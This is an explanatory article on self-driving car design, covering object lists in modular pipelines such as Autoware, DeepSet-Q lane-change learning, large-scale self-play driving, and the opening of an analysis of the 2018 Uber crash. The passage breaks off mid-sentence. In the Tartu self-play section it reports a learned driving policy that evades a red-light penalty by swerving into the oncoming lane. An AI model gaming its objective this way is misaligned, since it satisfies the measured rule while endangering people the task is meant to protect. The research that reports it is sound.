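# Modular and end-to-end self-driving: how object lists shape the car's decisions

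## The driving pipeline and the object list

A self-driving system turns a car's sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. For more than two decades, most developers built such systems as a modular pipeline, a chain of separately built parts that each pass a defined output to the next. Early in the chain, perception software reduces camera images and laser measurements to an object list, with one record for each detected car, cyclist or pedestrian. Each record has fields such as class, position, size, heading and speed. The modules that decide what the car does rely mainly on this list.

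In the 2020s several companies began to replace the object list. Some pass on learned features instead (vectors of numbers whose meaning comes from training, not from an engineer), and others use a single neural network from camera to steering. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, date the decisive turn to 2024–2025. The choice of design affects what the car can take into account when it decides and what engineers can check afterwards.

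### One street scene, module by module

Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient example because the format of the messages its modules exchange is public. Its default version is a classical modular pipeline.

Suppose a car running Autoware drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a city street. A cyclist rides 18 metres ahead, close to the kerb. A delivery van stands in the parking lane further on, and a pedestrian waits at a crosswalk beyond the van and waves. A child stands just past the van, half hidden by it. A plastic bag blows across the road.

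Sensing provides a point cloud (the points where the lidar's laser pulses hit something), camera images and, on some vehicles, radar detections. Localisation provides the car's position and speed, and a stored map provides the lanes, the stop lines and the crosswalk. According to Autoware's *Perception*, perception takes all of these as input, along with the planned route.

Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes three steps of object recognition within perception, which are detection, tracking and prediction. For detection, a neural network named CenterPoint by default searches the point cloud in a square that reaches 76.8 metres from the car in each direction, and keeps objects that score at least 0.35. A second method groups points that are close together into unlabelled clusters. Tracking then matches new detections to older ones to form tracks. Each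 track links the detections of one object over time, which gives the object an identity and a speed. The tracker publishes its tracks ten times a second, even when a detector misses a frame. Prediction uses the lanes on the map to extend each track into possible future paths.

Planning receives the finished list and works in stages, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*. Mission planning has already fixed the route as a sequence of lanes. Behaviour planning makes the high-level decisions, such as whether to follow the cyclist or pass, and whether to stop at the crosswalk. It outputs a rough path, with points about a metre apart, and the area in which the car may drive. Motion planning turns this into a trajectory, usually ten seconds long, with a position, speed and acceleration for every tenth of a second. A validation layer checks the trajectory, and control then computes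 the steering and braking needed to follow it.

The object list for this scene might look like this. The fields follow Autoware's message, and the values are illustrative. Positions are in metres ahead of the car and to its left, so a negative second number means the object is to the right.

| Object ID | Existence probability | Class (probability) | Position | Heading | Speed | Length × width × height | Predicted paths (confidence) |
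|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e | 0.94 | BICYCLE (0.91) | 18.0, −2.0 | 0° | 5.1 m/s | 1.8 × 0.6 × 1.7 m | straight on (0.8), pulls left (0.2) |
| 2ab0 | 0.98 | TRUCK (0.83) | 32.0, −2.9 | 1° | 0.0 m/s | 6.0 × 2.1 × 2.6 m | stays (1.0) |
| e45d | 0.88 | PEDESTRIAN (0.95) | 44.0, −4.5 | 90° | 0.1 m/s | 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.7 m | stays (0.6), crosses (0.4) |
| 91f3 | 0.97 | CAR (0.96) | 61.0, 3.4 | 180° | 10.8 m/s | 4.5 × 1.8 × 1.5 m | keeps lane (1.0) |

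The real message also includes each object's acceleration and gives a covariance (a measure of uncertainty) for position, velocity and acceleration. Other interfaces define "object" more broadly. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), the international standard for what sensors send to the unit that combines their data, defines four kinds: potentially moving objects, road objects, static objects and free space.

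### What the list leaves out

The child is missing from the object list. The detector reported something beside the van, but its score of 0.30 was below the threshold for creating a record.

Alternative classifications are often lost too. The table gives the van a 0.83 probability of being a truck but does not show how the other 0.17 is divided among other classes, though Autoware's message format has room for several classes per object, each with its own probability. Some sensors do report the alternatives. In ROS (the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software), the message for one Continental radar, *ContinentalArs548Object*, has eight separate scores, including ones for car, animal and unknown. If a module passes on only the top class, the next module cannot recover the others.

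The object list also omits the pedestrian's wave. Record e45d gives a class, a box, a heading and a speed near zero, but it has no field for hands or eyes, and none that connects it to another record. The pedestrian may be waving the car through or waving at the child to stay put, and these call for opposite responses. The list also doesn't connect the cyclist to the van blocking the cyclist's way, although a planner can work that out from their positions. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) objects more generally that a bounding box and a class label omit scene context that later modules could use.

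An engineer can always add a field to the object list. Some early systems, for instance, recorded whether a vehicle's turn signal was on, which Autoware's message does not. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, doubts that engineers would ever finish adding fields. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," he told Understanding AI in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

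Objects that fit no specific class get a coarse label or are not treated as obstacles. The label definitions in ROS's *ObjectClassification* include UNKNOWN and HAZARD, as well as OVER_DRIVABLE, for something like a leaf, and UNDER_DRIVABLE, for something like an overpass. The last two labels are in effect driving decisions, made in perception before the planner receives any data. Autoware's *Perception component design* excludes plastic bags, newspapers, smoke, grass and water splashes from the obstacles that the car must avoid.

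The object list also leaves out road condition. At 10 metres per second, a car needs about 7 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.7) and about 51 metres on ice (0.1). The crosswalk is 44 metres away, so the car can easily stop for the pedestrian on dry asphalt but not on ice, and the four records can be the same in both cases.

Perception also sends Autoware's planner some of what the object list lacks: the state of the traffic lights, a grid that marks the areas hidden from the sensors, and the raw obstacle points. The child's body may well produce such points, but they carry "no shape nor velocity information", according to Autoware's *Planning*. The planner uses them for emergency stops and similar safety functions. They may make the car stop at the last moment, but they are a poor basis for slowing down early.

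### When an omission matters

Most omissions from the object list do no harm. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe that two scenes can differ in many detections and still call for the same action, whereas a single missed object can change it. To test whether an omission at a given position matters, they add a hypothetical object there to the current list, rerun the planner, and check whether the action changes. For a braking controller, the sensitive positions form a corridor in front of the car. The corridor shortens once the car is slowing down and vanishes when the car is braking as hard as it can, because no stronger action is available.

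They used the test to decide which parts of a camera image to process at high resolution. On three driving datasets, their method produced the same action as full high-resolution processing in 97.5–98.7% of frames while using 22–27% of the pixels, so most of the image had no bearing on the decision. But the controller making that decision reads only objects, so the result is good evidence about missed vehicles but none about gestures or ice.

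A more general argument covers every kind of omission. Let X stand for everything the sensors have recorded, and let L = f(X) be the object list that perception computes from it. Take any policy that maps lists to actions. A policy with access to X can first compute f(X) and then apply the list policy, and in this way it can copy the list policy at every moment. It follows that

lowest achievable expected cost using X ≤ lowest achievable expected cost using L.

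The best policy that sees only the object list cannot do better than the best policy that sees the sensor data. *On Experiments* (2025) gives a short proof of the general result, which is the easy half of a theorem David Blackwell published in 1951 and 1953. The result holds for any prior beliefs and any loss function, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

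The two sides are equal when the best action depends on the sensor data only through the list, which means that all sets of sensor readings that produce the same list must share a best action. When they don't, the list policy suffers a loss that no downstream processing can remove. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) calls this loss irreducible regret. To avoid it, the list only needs to preserve differences in the sensor data that would change what the car ought to do. It can leave out the colour of the van, for example, but not the ice on the road.

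In the example of the child, suppose the detector gives a 30% probability that a person is there, and that a person really is there in three out of ten such cases. Perception deletes every detection below 50%, so the object list shows a clear road beside the van and the planner drives on. Assign a loss of 100 to a collision and 1 to braking, and assume that a car that does not brake will hit whoever is there. Driving on then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, compared with 1 for braking. With these losses, braking is the better choice at any probability above 1%. A threshold of 50% would be right only if the loss from braking were half the loss from a collision.

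A better planner could do little to allow for the deleted detections. Suppose that such a 30% detection occurs in one of every thousand moments with a clear list, and that the road really is clear in the other 999. The planner receives the same list each time, so it has to do the same thing each time. Always braking gives a loss of 1 per moment, while always driving on gives an average loss of 0.03, so driving on is the best policy based on the list alone. A policy that also used the detector's score would brake only in the moment with the 30% detection, for an average loss of 0.001. The threshold therefore adds 0.029 to the average loss per moment.

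Real thresholds are lower than 50%, though not as low as 1%. Autoware's lidar detector requires a score of 0.35 and its camera-only detector requires 0.2, so with a score of 0.30 the child may reach the object list in a car that runs the camera-only detector but not in one that runs the lidar detector. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because weak false detections are common and a car that brakes for all of them is useless and sometimes dangerous. The right threshold also depends on speed, distance and the traffic behind the car, but a fixed threshold inside the detector doesn't change with them.

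All of this concerns ideal policies, but a network that learns its policy from a limited number of drives may do better with the object list. A one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers, while the table above contains a few dozen. A network that takes pixels as input has to learn to recognise cyclists before it can learn to give way to them.

Older research supports this. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, found no case in which a driving network trained from sensor data to output by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) matched one trained by imitation learning (copying recorded expert driving). The likely reason, according to the survey, was that rewards give too weak a signal to train a deep perception network. Reinforcement learning did work when the policy received exact information from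 the simulator, and the field's solutions relied heavily on compact descriptions of the scene. Developers have since adopted a standard recipe, described by Nebot and Berrio Perez, of training first on human driving from large fleets and then applying reinforcement learning to rare cases. More data reduces the object list's advantage in learning but does not reduce the loss from what the list omits.

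### End-to-end training and single-network driving

The phrase "end-to-end" is used in two senses. Sometimes it refers to a way of training that uses the error in the final driving output to adjust every part of the network, back to the sensor input. Sometimes it refers to a design in which one network maps sensor data to a trajectory or to steering and braking, with no object list that the decision must pass through. It is clearer to call the first "end-to-end training" and the second "single-network driving".

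The 2026 comparison papers mostly use "end-to-end" to describe a system's design. Kapse defines end-to-end learning as a direct mapping from sensor inputs to the car's actuators, and Nebot and Berrio Perez contrast it with splitting the task into modules. Earlier, Chen and colleagues had required only that the whole program be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate during training how a small change to any internal number would alter the final error. They noted that such a system may still have modules and intermediate outputs. In a March 2025 interview that Understanding AI quotes, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov likewise said, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." He favoured a few large components, and said that the field had not agreed on whether there should be only one.

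A conventional object list hinders end-to-end training. With a threshold of 0.5, raising the child's score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the list, so the driving error provides no training signal to raise the score. Choosing a single top class causes the same problem. Designers who want both modules and end-to-end training usually pass learned features from one module to the next. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes a planned redesign with one step that combines modules with end-to-end training and a later step that uses a single network.

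The standard argument for separate modules is that they make engineering easier. If the car brakes for no reason, someone can open the object list, find a pedestrian who was not there, and conclude that perception was at fault. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* lists transparency among the reasons for its layers, along with easier collaboration and the ability to swap in another group's module. Developers can also check each module on its own. Dolgov's company, for example, can compare the objects its perception module reports with those known to be in a scene, without involving the rest of the system. This is very useful to a developer who has to show regulators that a car is safe.

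One criticism of the modular pipeline is that its modules have mismatched objectives. Developers usually train a detector to maximise mean average precision, a score for how completely and accurately it finds objects of each class. This score counts a missed car on the far side of a car park as much as a missed car in the lane ahead. Planning aims at safety and comfort, and Chen and colleagues point out that the two objectives don't necessarily align. Errors also compound. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision, even if every later module works correctly. Later modules also cannot recover information that perception has discarded. Autoware's documentation acknowledges the opposite problem, that perception may process objects that planning does not need.

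The comparison papers don't settle how to weigh these considerations. Kapse proposes twelve yes-or-no criteria for choosing a design and applies them to ten published systems from 1989 to 2023. The recommendation at least partly matched the actual design in seven. The sample is small, was scored in hindsight, and ends before the commercial shift that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. They object to the modular pipeline because nobody can write a rule for every rare situation, lidar and detailed maps are expensive, and such systems need constant upkeep. These objections apply to hand-written rules and costly equipment, not to the object list itself. A learned planner can read the list without using hand-written rules, provided its network can accept an input whose length changes from one moment to the next.

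## A lane-change decision maker built for object lists

The object list for the street scene had four records, and a slightly lower detection threshold would have given it five. Hand-written rules can loop over a list of any length, but an ordinary neural network needs a fixed number of input positions, chosen by an engineer before training, because its first layer has separate weights for each one. The list also has no natural order, since the cyclist's record could come first or last and the scene would be the same.

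Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), from the University of Freiburg and BMW, designed a learned decision maker around these two properties in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DeepSet-Q, uses reinforcement learning to make high-level decisions on a highway, choosing whether the car keeps its lane or moves left or right. The network is tiny, but much larger systems have since used nearly the same input design.

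### Workarounds for a fixed input

The simplest workaround is to give the decision maker only the n nearest cars. With n = 2, the input leaves out a third car even if it is well within sensor range and slow enough to make a lane change pointless.

The designer also has to choose an order for the n cars. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving*, explain why any sorting rule causes problems. Suppose the rule sorts by distance, and two cars in different lanes are 30.0 and 30.1 metres away. If the farther car moves 20 centimetres closer, the two records swap places and the input jumps, although the traffic has hardly changed. The network then has to learn to give nearly the same output for two very different inputs. Without a sorting rule, it has to learn that all orderings are equivalent, and ten cars have 3,628,800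 orderings.

A relational grid assigns cars to slots by their place in traffic. Huegle and colleagues tested a version with slots for two cars ahead and two behind, in the self-driving car's own lane and in two lanes on each side. That makes 20 cars with two numbers each (distance and speed), plus three numbers about the self-driving car, for 43 inputs. An empty slot gets the values of an imaginary car at the edge of sensor range, travelling at the same speed as the self-driving car. A car three lanes away has no slot, even if it is about to merge towards the gap. A larger grid for 42 cars gave very erratic results.

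An occupancy grid is a coarse picture of the road from above, which a convolutional network (the standard type for images) can process. The grid in this study had 80 cells along the road and 5 across, one for each lane. Small cells require more computation and are mostly empty, while large cells blur the positions of the cars. The grid also leaves out anything beyond its edge, so on a five-lane road a car in the far left lane has no information about the two lanes on the far right. Doubling the length to 160 cells made the results worse after the same amount of training.

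A recurrent network reads the records one at a time and updates an internal memory, so it accepts a list of any length, but its output normally depends on the order of the records. An existing design called Set2Set removes this dependence by having the network repeatedly take a weighted average over all the records. Huegle and colleagues built a second decision maker, Set2Set-Q, from it for comparison. Recurrent networks are hard to train, and Set2Set-Q scored worst of the learned designs.

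### Learning the value of a lane change

DeepSet-Q uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The car takes the action with the highest Q.

Here the three actions are to keep the lane, change left and change right, and the network chooses one every two seconds. The reward for each step is

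r = 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_desired − p,

where v is the car's speed and p is 0.01 for a lane change and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the desired speed is 24 metres per second and the car is stuck behind another at 18. Each step in this lane gives a reward of 1 − 6/24 = 0.75. With γ = 0.9, chosen here for illustration, staying forever is worth 0.75 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.5. Changing lanes incurs a penalty of 0.01, so the first step gives 0.74. If the next lane is clear and the car gets up to speed at once, every later step gives 1, for a total of 0.74 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.74, so changing lanes is better. Driving just 0.24 metres per second faster for a single step would offset the penalty.

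The network learns such values from recorded transitions. Each transition contains a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the three actions a′ available in the next state. A maximum over noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Huegle and colleagues trained two networks and used the lower prediction. The target depends on what followed the action and not on why the driver chose it, so the recorded driver does not have to be a good one.

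The state includes the car's own speed and whether there is a lane to its left and to its right. For each other car within 80 metres, it includes three numbers: the distance along the road divided by 80 metres, the difference in speed divided by the car's own speed, and the number of lanes across (−1 for one lane to the left). DeepSet-Q omits the other fields in Autoware's record, which are unnecessary on a simulated highway where every vehicle is a car 4.5 metres long.

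### Adding up the cars

To handle a list of any length in any order, DeepSet-Q borrows a design from Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*. It computes

Ψ(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)),

where x₁ to xₙ are the records of the n cars. The small network φ turns each record into a vector of 80 numbers, using the same weights for every car. The vectors are added position by position, which always gives 80 numbers however many cars there are. A second small network, ρ, condenses the sum to 20 numbers. The final layers combine these with the three numbers about the car itself and output one Q-value for each action. By the layer sizes in the paper, the whole network has only about 23,000 adjustable weights.

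A smaller version can be worked out by hand. Let d be the relative distance and l the relative lane, and ignore speed. Let φ have three outputs, for the left lane (k = −1), the car's own lane (k = 0) and the right lane (k = 1):

φₖ(x) = max(0, 1 − |d| − |l − k|).

Each output measures how close the other car is if that car is in lane k, and is zero otherwise.

| Car | Place | d | l | φ(x): left, own, right |
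|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 m ahead, own lane | 0.3 | 0 | (0, 0.7, 0) |
| B | 40 m ahead, left lane | 0.5 | −1 | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| C | 16 m behind, right lane | −0.2 | 1 | (0, 0, 0.8) |

The sum, (0.5, 0.7, 0.8), measures how crowded the left, current and right lanes are. If the value of each action is 1 minus the crowding in the lane it leads to, changing left is worth 0.5, staying 0.3 and changing right 0.2, so the car moves left.

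If the cars are listed in the order C, A, B, the sum is (0, 0, 0.8) + (0, 0.7, 0) + (0.5, 0, 0), which is again (0.5, 0.7, 0.8), so the decision is the same. This independence from order is called permutation invariance. A unit in an ordinary network might instead multiply the first car's distance by 3, the second's by 2 and the third's by 1. It would output 0.9 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.7 for the order A, B, C and −0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the order C, A, B.

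A fourth car, D, drives in the left lane 8 metres behind. Its vector is (0.9, 0, 0), so the sum becomes (1.4, 0.7, 0.8). The values are now −0.4 for left, 0.3 for staying and 0.2 for right, so the car keeps its lane. The network handles the fourth record without any change.

### What the network controls

DeepSet-Q chooses only the lane. A lower layer sets the acceleration needed to reach the desired speed, and a safety module keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. If the network chooses a lane change that the safety module classifies as unsafe, the car stays in its lane. The reward has no term for collisions because the safety module is meant to prevent them.

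Other researchers made the same split at the time. *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (2019) combines a learned choice of lane with hand-written rules for speed and for correcting the trajectory. The split makes learning much easier, since the network has only three actions to compare and doesn't need thousands of crashes to learn to avoid them. But it also rules out some ordinary driving. A human driver who wants to move left may slow down a little to fit into a gap behind the next car. DeepSet-Q can't plan this, because none of its three actions changes the speed.

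### The highway test

Huegle and colleagues tested DeepSet-Q in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on a three-lane ring road 1,000 metres long. The other drivers differed in top speed, eagerness to overtake and willingness to cooperate. To collect training data, a car changed lanes at random whenever the safety module allowed it, in traffic of 30 to 60 cars. This produced 500,000 transitions, or about 280 hours of driving at one decision every two seconds. All the networks learned only from recordings like these, without driving during training.

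The group gave the input layers of each design the same amount of tuning and trained each design ten times. They tested in 260 scenarios on the three-lane road, with 20 random scenarios at each of 13 traffic levels from 30 to 90 cars, and in another 260 with five lanes. They also repeated the training with a second set of 500,000 transitions, none of which had more than six surrounding cars. The table gives mean scores on the three-lane road. The score is presumably the total reward over a test drive, so a higher score means the car spent more time near its desired speed.

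| Input design | 30 cars | 90 cars | 30 cars, trained on at most six | 90 cars, trained on at most six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 215.5 | 126.7 | 213.9 | 117.1 |
| Occupancy grid | 203.2 | 123.9 | 179.6 | 106.6 |
| Relational grid | 201.6 | 121.2 | 187.3 | 113.4 |
| Set2Set | 165.0 | 110.0 | 150.1 | 103.6 |

With 30 cars on the road, Deep Sets scored 6% higher than the occupancy grid. With 90 cars the lead shrank to 2%, which is less than the typical variation between training runs of the same design. In dense traffic, cars have little room to manoeuvre, so choosing a better lane gains little.

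After training on at most six cars, Deep Sets lost less than 1% of its score at 30 cars, while the occupancy grid lost 12% and the relational grid 7%. Huegle and colleagues take this as evidence that Deep Sets generalises better to unseen situations. But with 30 cars on a 1,000-metre ring, only about five others are within 80 metres of the car on average, so training on up to six cars already covers most of these scenes.

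The harder test used 90 cars, with about 14 in range. Deep Sets' score fell 8%, slightly more than the relational grid's 6%. Deep Sets still scored highest, but its lead of 3.7 points was smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment therefore supports Deep Sets as a better way to learn from limited data, but gives only weak evidence that it works better on lists much longer than those in training.

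A likely reason for the better learning is that φ uses the same weights for all cars, so every car in every transition helps train them. In the relational grid, the slot for the second car behind in the far right lane has its own weights, which get useful training only when a car is there.

In the five-lane scenarios, the networks were tested on a wider road than the one they had trained on. The occupancy grid did worse than Deep Sets there in heavy traffic. Huegle and colleagues suspect this is because the grid cuts off the outermost lanes, but they say the question needs more analysis.

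### An exact list

SUMO supplied the object list directly, giving the correct lane, position and speed of every car in range. As a first step towards real perception, the group added random noise to the distances and speeds, and performance fell only a little. They still assumed each car's lane was correct, and they did not remove any real cars or add false ones.

Cars missing from the list are the more serious problem. Suppose the detector misses car D in the worked example. The sum goes back to (0.5, 0.7, 0.8), and the car decides to move left, into a lane where another car is 8 metres behind. In SUMO, the safety module would block the move because it has the simulator's exact data. On a real road, a safety module that relied on the same list would allow it. As with the child beside the van, no change to the network can make up for the missing record. Huegle and colleagues named tests on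 a physical car as future work.

### Lanes, signs and neighbours

DeepSet-Q accepts a single list with one kind of object. A car in real traffic must also account for lanes that begin and end, signs and traffic lights, and each kind has different fields. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to several lists as DeepScene-Q. Each kind of object has its own encoder (for example, φ¹ for vehicles and φ² for lanes). The encoders all output vectors of the same length, so the network can add them into one sum for the whole scene.

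For the test they added an extra fast lane to two 250-metre stretches of the ring. When the agent reached a sign 200 metres before the start or end of a lane, it received updated distances in its lane records. SUMO's rule-based driver rarely used the fast lanes. DeepScene-Q spent 39% of its driving time in them, although they ran along only half of the ring. When the group limited the lane information to the car's own lane and its two neighbours, performance collapsed because the fast lane was often missing from the input.

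The separate encoders made little difference. A plain DeepSet-Q network did about as well when it received the same lane information in fixed positions, with dummy values for missing lanes, so the gain came from the information itself. The more flexible format of the separate encoders would matter more at a city junction, where the number of lanes isn't known in advance.

Because φ encodes each car separately, the rest of the network has to work out any relation between two cars, such as one closing in on another, from the sum. The same paper proposes an alternative, Graph-Q, which links each car to the nearest cars ahead and behind in its own and neighbouring lanes. Before the sum, a graph network mixes each car's vector with those of the cars it is linked to. On the three-lane ring, Graph-Q beat Deep Sets at every traffic level except the lightest, and the difference at 90 cars was statistically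 significant (p = 0.001). On the road with fast lanes, where cars interacted less, Deep Sets did slightly better.

Most of the benefit came from the car's own neighbours. Linking all nearby cars to each other added only a little.

### How much a sum can hold

In the worked example, the left lane had a total of 1.4 from two cars with values of 0.5 and 0.9. Two cars with values of 0.7 each, one 24 metres ahead and one 24 metres behind, would give the same total. The first situation is more dangerous because one car is only 8 metres behind. A sum can therefore lose information even when the object list is perfect.

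With a suitable φ, this need not happen. Zaheer and colleagues proved that every permutation-invariant function can be written as ρ(Σφ(x)) if the records come from a countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the theorem does not cover them. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) explains that another version covers continuous values for sets of a fixed size.

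Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, showed that the countable case is a poor guide to practice. It allows a φ that packs a whole set into a single number, but such a φ is too discontinuous for any neural network to represent. When φ and ρ are continuous and each record is a single number, a sum with fewer components than the largest set has members cannot represent some functions, even one as simple as the largest value in the set. DeepSet-Q's sum has 80 components for an average of about 14 cars in the densest traffic, so this limit probably did not affect it.

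Duan and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, state that for up to N cars with d numbers each, N × d + 1 components are enough for some φ to give every possible set of cars its own sum. For 20 cars with five numbers each, that is 101 components.

Their proof has a gap because it uses a φ that outputs the powers of each field separately, so the sums don't preserve which values belong to the same car. Take two cars, with distance and speed both scaled from 0 to 1. In one scene the near car is slow and the far car is fast, (0, 0) and (1, 1). In another the near car is fast and the far car is slow, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both scenes have one distance of 0 and one of 1, and one speed of 0 and one of 1, so all the sums are equal. Yet a car approaching from behind should brake in only one of them. A φ that also outputs distance times speed distinguishes the scenes, since the products add up to 1 in the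 first and 0 in the second. A trained network may well learn such a product, but the proof does not show that 101 components are always enough.

Their experiment gives better support for the method. They trained networks to reproduce six artificial functions of up to 20 objects, and the learned sum had 62.2% less error on average than a sorted list. The functions contain operations that matter in driving, such as finding the minimum over all objects, but the experiment did not involve any driving.

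### Self-play at scale

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used a similar input design for a far larger experiment at Apple. They wrote a simulator, GIGAFLOW, in which one network controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. In this method, known as self-play, the surrounding traffic improves as the network does. Each road user has its own size and its own weights for the parts of the reward, so their behavior varies. Some are cautious, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

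In training, the network receives records for the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres. Each record has a position, orientation, velocity, length, width and height above the ground plane. Other lists contain points along the lanes, points along the road edges, and stop lines with their traffic lights. Each list has its own encoder, as in DeepScene-Q. The network then takes the largest value in each position of the encoded vectors, instead of the sum used in DeepSet-Q. In the worked example, this would give the left lane 0.9 instead of 1.4.

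Keeping only the 20 nearest road users is a version of the old n-nearest workaround. Here it saves memory and trains the network on incomplete information. But n is no longer built into the network, and in one later test Cusumano-Towner and colleagues raised it to 40 without retraining.

The network's role is very different from that in DeepSet-Q. It chooses among twelve actions, each combining one of four rates of change in forward acceleration with one of three in sideways acceleration. None of these actions is a manoeuvre, but the network learned during training to change lanes, make three-point turns and detour around the block. The reward penalises collisions, and no separate safety module can veto an action.

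Training used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs new driving data from the current policy at every stage. Huegle and colleagues had tried PPO with Deep Sets and given it up, partly because it needed so much more training. GIGAFLOW made that much training practical. A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and a trillion transitions, two million times as many as DeepSet-Q was trained on, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of under $5 per million kilometres, a run costs less than $8,000.

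The same policy, with no further training, beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100, while the strongest hand-designed driver scored 90, 92 and 83 when Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reran it. On nuPlan, which uses scenes recorded in real cities, it scored 93.8, and the previous best was 92.2. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of scenarios, compared with 4.59% for the best earlier learned policy. The researchers reviewed all 187 of those 0.43% collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

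In CARLA, the policy was a privileged planner that received the simulator's exact object list, and it had trained on distorted copies of CARLA's own maps. The other two benchmarks are better evidence because their object lists come from real sensor recordings, with hidden objects and wrong traffic-light states. The policy coped with these even though the noise in its training was very simple. However, software that labels a recording after the drive can use later frames to correct earlier ones, which a car on the road cannot do.

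The best-known figure from the paper is an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents. It comes from a test in which all 50 drivers were copies of the policy, set to be cautious. The test shows that these copies drive extremely well among themselves, but it doesn't show how they would drive among people. *SPACeR* (2025) says that divergence from human behaviour is one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. *TerraZero* (2026) also objects that GIGAFLOW trained entirely on synthetic maps.

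### A smaller attempt in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to follow the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run the policy on a real car. They compared a Deep Sets network with a Transformer, which lets every record influence the encoding of every other, much as the links do in Graph-Q. Each network had about 600,000 weights, a tenth of GIGAFLOW's total, and trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor.

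The Transformer is slower, so it got through only 57 years of driving in that time, compared with 630 for Deep Sets. It still collided about half as often in Waymax (2.2% of scenarios versus 4.3%) and completed more of the standard CARLA routes on average (84% versus 56%). This suggests that modeling relations between objects is worth the extra computation, as Graph-Q's results had suggested for dense traffic. However, the two designs had nearly the same overall CARLA score (29 and 30, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93), largely because the Transformer ran more red lights.

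Most of those violations came from a difference in rules. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, but the training simulator did not. In about 16% of the cases that Sisask and colleagues inspected, however, the policy had learned to avoid the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane. The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, so the car could drive around it.

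They also found that a policy may not use all the information in its input. In 63 test scenes, a car on a side road with a stop line met a car on the main road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers removed the stop lines from the input, the outcome changed in only one scene. Training had included no reward for giving way at these lines, so the policy was not directly trained to use them. For a new field in the object list to affect the car's decisions, the policy must therefore also be trained to use it, through either the reward or the training data.

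Sisask and colleagues say that assuming perfect observation is a more fundamental limitation of their work. They consider it realistic to have an exact map of one city, but not to detect other road users exactly, and they conclude that training must include hidden objects and detection errors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also say that their work largely leaves out perception, and that a working system would have to model it much more closely.

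Two projects change the input instead. *Pictura* (2026) objects that self-play agents act on exact data that almost no on-board sensors could supply. It draws the simulator's boxes and lanes as a simple, non-photorealistic image from the driver's viewpoint, which is fast enough for self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains from pixels. Reinforcement learning would need too much driving to train a network large enough to process images, so the project uses a form of imitation in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the learner gets into.

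## Three crashes: Uber 2018, Cruise 2023 and Waymo 2023

The self-play policies were trained on exact object lists or on lists with very simple noise. Cars on public roads must handle worse errors, and after a serious crash investigators sometimes publish what the software computed moment by moment. In the Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 and the Cruise crash in San Francisco in 2023, the car's sensors detected a pedestrian several seconds before the car hit her. The software then made errors in tracking her movements and in the decisions it based on that tracking. In Phoenix in 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck after their software mispredicted where it would go.

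### Tempe: history lost at each change of class

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with a driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was travelling along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had computed. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that perception classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other" (unknown). The software then predicted where the object would go from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to drive along that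 lane.

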